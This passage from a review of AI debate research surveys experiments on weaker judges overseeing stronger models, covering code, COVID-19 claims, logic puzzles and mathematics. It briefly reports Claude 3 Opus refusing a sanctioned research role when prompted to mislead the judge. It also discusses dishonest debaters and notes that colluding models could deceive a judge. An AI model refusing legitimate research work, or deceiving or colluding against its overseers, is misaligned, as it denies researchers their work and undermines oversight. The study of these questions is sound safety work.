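Unless GPT-3.5 was trained as a judge, no debater raised its accuracy above the blind judge's. Training it on debates by a mixture of stronger and weaker models also failed, presumably because it learned to ignore them.

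It is less clear what the judges learned. GPT-4o mini also improved from 73.0% to 77.65% when it judged debates between copies of itself, so about three quarters of its gain did not depend on stronger debaters. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from judging debates between its own copies. George and colleagues note that honesty training may stop a model from arguing well for an answer it would otherwise reject as false. A judge trained on 500 debates could learn to recognise the weaker arguments that result, which would raise accuracy here but fail against a debater that readily deceives. The study did not include consultancy, which might have shown whether one explanation from GPT-4o would have helped as much as two.

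Accuracy also rose with the debaters' Elo ratings. A commenter objected that the judge had trained on GPT-4o's debates, so debates between weaker models were less familiar to it as well as less skilful. The author replied that the ratings were about the same with an untrained judge. But familiarity could still explain the rise in accuracy.

### Non-programmers judging code

The New York University group wanted a wider gap in expertise than exists between any two language models. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024), by one of the group's researchers, describes how they asked people who had never programmed to decide what a short computer program would return. The judges could see the whole program but couldn't read it properly. They could also use a search engine.

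Five people who had judged for Khan and colleagues took part in two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies.

| Pilot | Debaters and consultants | Correct with debate | Correct with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier programs | GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder programs | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The numbers are far too small to rank the two methods. The researcher doesn't count them against debate, because the near-perfect consultancy scores show that the dishonest models fooled no one. For example, the judge had to say what a program that counts sentences beginning with "I" returns for "Hello world". The answer is 0. A consultant who had to argue for 1 claimed that the text met the condition in an "abstract" and "metaphorical" way, and the judge took this as a sign of lying.

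Harder programs made the dishonest models somewhat more willing to argue, but the honest models made more mistakes on them. Claude 3 Opus also refused to take part if its prompt hinted at misleading the judge. The group dropped the project, and the researcher concluded that such experiments need models that can lie persuasively.

Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates were about the same program. It looks like it converts numbers to another base, and the judge had to say what it returns for 8 in base 3. The correct conversion is 22. But in the version printed in the post, one line subtracts where it should divide, so the program returns 222. Someone who understood base conversion but couldn't trace the code would have had good reason to choose the wrong answer.

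### Contested claims about COVID-19

A year later, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims that people already have opinions about. They selected 121 true and false statements about COVID-19, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease, and the other half believed that it was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

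Each judge first said whether a claim was true, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and answered again. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

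Debate scored 10 points higher than consultancy overall. The advantage was 15 points for mainstream judges and a non-significant 5 points for sceptical ones. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate, so the difference between them came from consultancy, which made mainstream judges worse.

Judges were also better calibrated after a debate than after consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively (lower is better). A judge who always answered 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy judges did.

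As in the story experiments, judges agreed too readily with a lone consultant. From Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges accepted 84% of correct consultants' claims and 63% of incorrect consultants' claims, or about 73% overall. Judges who agreed that often could have reached only about 77% accuracy, even if they had disagreed only with incorrect consultants. When a consultant argued against a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge gave it up about half the time.

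Two features of the design weaken the comparison. Consultancy came first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practiced and more careful as a group. Their accuracy before the sessions was only 2 points higher, but practice and care might matter mostly when judges weigh arguments.

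The models acting as debaters and consultants in this experiment had a collection of web sources for each claim, some reliable and some misleading, but the judges saw only what the models cited. In this respect the experiment resembles a debate about a story the judge cannot read, except that these judges began with knowledge and opinions of their own.

### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) used a format in which neither debater has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. A proposer writes a solution to a problem. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees with the solution and explains why. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the exchange, then judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends the solution and there is no critic.

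The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. A later version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same team, added competition mathematics.

Many of the solutions were correct, so a judge could score well by approving everything. To prevent this, Elasky and colleagues used a measure called macro-F1. For solutions the judge calls correct, let *P* be the share that really are correct, and let *R* be the share of all correct solutions that the judge accepts. Then

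F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The same calculation for incorrect solutions gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all of them is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.378, because the F1 for incorrect solutions is zero.

The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in four conditions. The first column is the closest to a judge working alone.

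| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
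| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy significantly on five of the eight rows: both logic pairs, the stronger Qwen pair on code and mathematics, and gpt-oss on mathematics. In the gpt-oss case, however, the judge scored 0.750 from the solution alone (first column) and 0.746 after a debate, so debate only avoided the harm caused by consultancy's one-sided defence. Debate clearly improved on the solution alone in four rows, by at least 15 points in three of them.

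On code and logic, the gains came mostly from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected correct ones about equally often with both.

A single critique gave almost all of the benefit. In these three pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. On code, a second consultant helped the stronger Qwen judge less than a critic did, so the extra computation does not explain the gain.

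The size of the effect depends on the prompt. When the judge had a simpler prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy on code fell from 14 points to 7 for the stronger Qwen pair, because the judge did better with consultancy. In an earlier experiment with different models, Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful benefit from debate on code or logic.

### Whether the judge checks or copies

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to work. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what the critic claims. In the two code pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge.

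To test the second condition, the researchers examined correct verdicts and scored whether the judge had done its own checking. In the pairs that benefited, it had done so in 78% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

The evidence seems stronger for the first condition than for the second. The checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show what judges do when the critic misleads them. In the later post, the stronger Qwen judge's recall on code, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problems that fool the critic are probably harder, which explains part of the drop. But according to the post, much of the judge's apparent skill is probably just agreeing with the critic without checking.

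The scores are also consistent with the judge copying the critic. In the pairs that benefited, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. If it did copy the critic, a developer who trusted the critic could drop the judge, and one who didn't would have little reason to trust the verdict.

A commenter on the post made a related objection, that a critic free to agree is a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debater. The commenter said scalable oversight needs tests of the adversarial case. The team accepted that the format was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial formats under training. The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate. In reply, the team reported plain accuracy, which was also significantly higher for debate than for consultancy in the same five rows, by 2.5 to 10.9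 points.

### People improve while most models do not

In the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, models also judged debates on the same science and technology topics as people. The people became more accurate, but most of the models did not.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
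| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, did far worse with the debate than without it.

The models started so high because the facts were probably in their training data. The people hadn't seen those facts before, and Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, rather than when the judge has to give up a belief. Even when no text is hidden, then, the debaters can know more than the judge, and for a person new to the topic, that extra knowledge plays much the same role as the hidden story.

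The researchers also gave models a false belief in their instructions and tested whether debate would correct it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% as it moved further towards the false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose, but only from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

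The human result is encouraging but small. The percentages correspond to 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Chance could explain both the final score of 57.6% and its 9-point difference from the final score in consultancy. The improvement during the debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but some of it could have come from people who started with a wrong belief and became unsure.

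Combining judges raised the final accuracy somewhat. When groups voted after the debate, with confident members' votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with each other didn't help people further.

### When debate helps without a hidden text

Debate most clearly helped when the debaters knew a useful fact that the judge didn't, as when people judged unfamiliar technology, or could find flaws that the judge couldn't, as with the stronger critics on code and logic. It added little, and sometimes did harm, when the judge already knew the answer. Debaters also had no useful knowledge to give the judge when they didn't know the answer themselves, as seemed to be the case for GPT-4 on GPQA.

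The judge also has to be able to use the debate. Gemma 7B in 2024 and Gemma 3 4B in 2026 both did worse with debate than without it. This suggests that debate helps judges in a middle range of ability, who are weak enough to need help but strong enough to benefit from it. But people are hard to place on a scale of model ability, and George and colleagues turned a judge that could not use debates into one that could with only 500 examples, so some of the apparent lack of ability may be a lack of practice.

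It is less clear whether judges should reason for themselves. Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to think step by step before the verdict either made no difference to accuracy or lowered it, perhaps because weak judges relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. Elasky and colleagues found that judges did the most independent checking in the pairs where debate worked. The judges in this later study were much stronger, so their checks may have been more useful.

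Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that hiding the text is a poor way to simulate a judge who is less able than the debaters, because quotes can supply missing facts, but a judge who cannot follow an argument may be misled even with all the facts. They tested weaker models as judges on expert-level questions where two stronger models had given different answers, one of them correct. In ordinary debate, where each model had to keep its answer, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, no better than chance.

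In their alternative, the models look for the point on which their disagreement turns and may change their minds. Judges then scored 62.1%. A simplified version of their analysis explains why:

judge accuracy ≈ P(both models end on the correct answer) + q × P(the models still disagree)

Here *q* is how often the judge picks correctly between two conflicting answers. In debate the models always disagree, so accuracy equals *q*, which is about one half for a weak judge. If the models can agree, accuracy depends much less on the judge. But this requires honest models, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Two models that agreed to deceive the judge would almost always succeed, and debate is meant to handle models that might try to do so.

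### What could replace verified quotes

Judges in the story debates could rely on verified quotes even when they trusted neither debater. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people overseeing a far more capable system would have a tool like this. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is a counterexample, an input for which a program gives the wrong result.

An early version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives an example from a programming task. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure of *n* points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was smaller than *n*. On its own, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic then pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. With three points the total must be at least 5, but the program would accept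 a request for 3. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

A counterexample can settle more than a verified quote, because one failing input proves that a program is wrong. This kind of evidence favours a critic who objects, since no single input can prove that a program is right.

Somebody also has to run the check. In another case from the same post, the critic correctly said that a program failed when *n* was 0, where it prints 4. The judge wrote out a table of tests, invented a line of code that handled this case, and rejected the objection with high confidence. A tool that ran the program and showed the result would have settled the question, much as the labels on quotes do in the story experiments.

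If judges could run the programs, some debates would be unnecessary. The New York University judges only had to say what a program returns, which they could have found out by running it. But in the competition problems, someone first has to find an input that breaks the program, and the critic does this.

Mathematics is harder to check through debate if the judge rules only on the final answer. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense, even on recent olympiad problems they were unlikely to have memorised. A critic could expose an error in the reasoning without showing that the answer was wrong. The team proposes grading solutions step by step, so that each claim the critic attacks counts towards the verdict. George and colleagues suggest giving debaters logic-checking programs. Such a program might have prevented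 some of Gemini Pro 1.5's mistakes in judging the logic puzzles.

A judge cannot check claims about the world by searching a complete text or running a program. In the COVID-19 debates, the models could cite sources, but GPT-4o had expanded the search results into longer passages, so a cited passage might not contain the source's exact words. The researchers had also supplied misleading sources that supported the false version of each claim, and a quote checker would have accepted accurate quotes from those too.

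Letting judges search the web did not solve the problem in the code pilots. Judges averaged only about one or two searches per session, and some searched for variable names that the programmer had made up, which no website could explain. The researcher found this discouraging, because a dishonest model could invent its own consistent rules for the programming language if judges didn't look up the real ones. A commenter suggested that judges ask both debaters what to search for, which would give each debater a reason to point the judge to evidence that the other would rather leave out.
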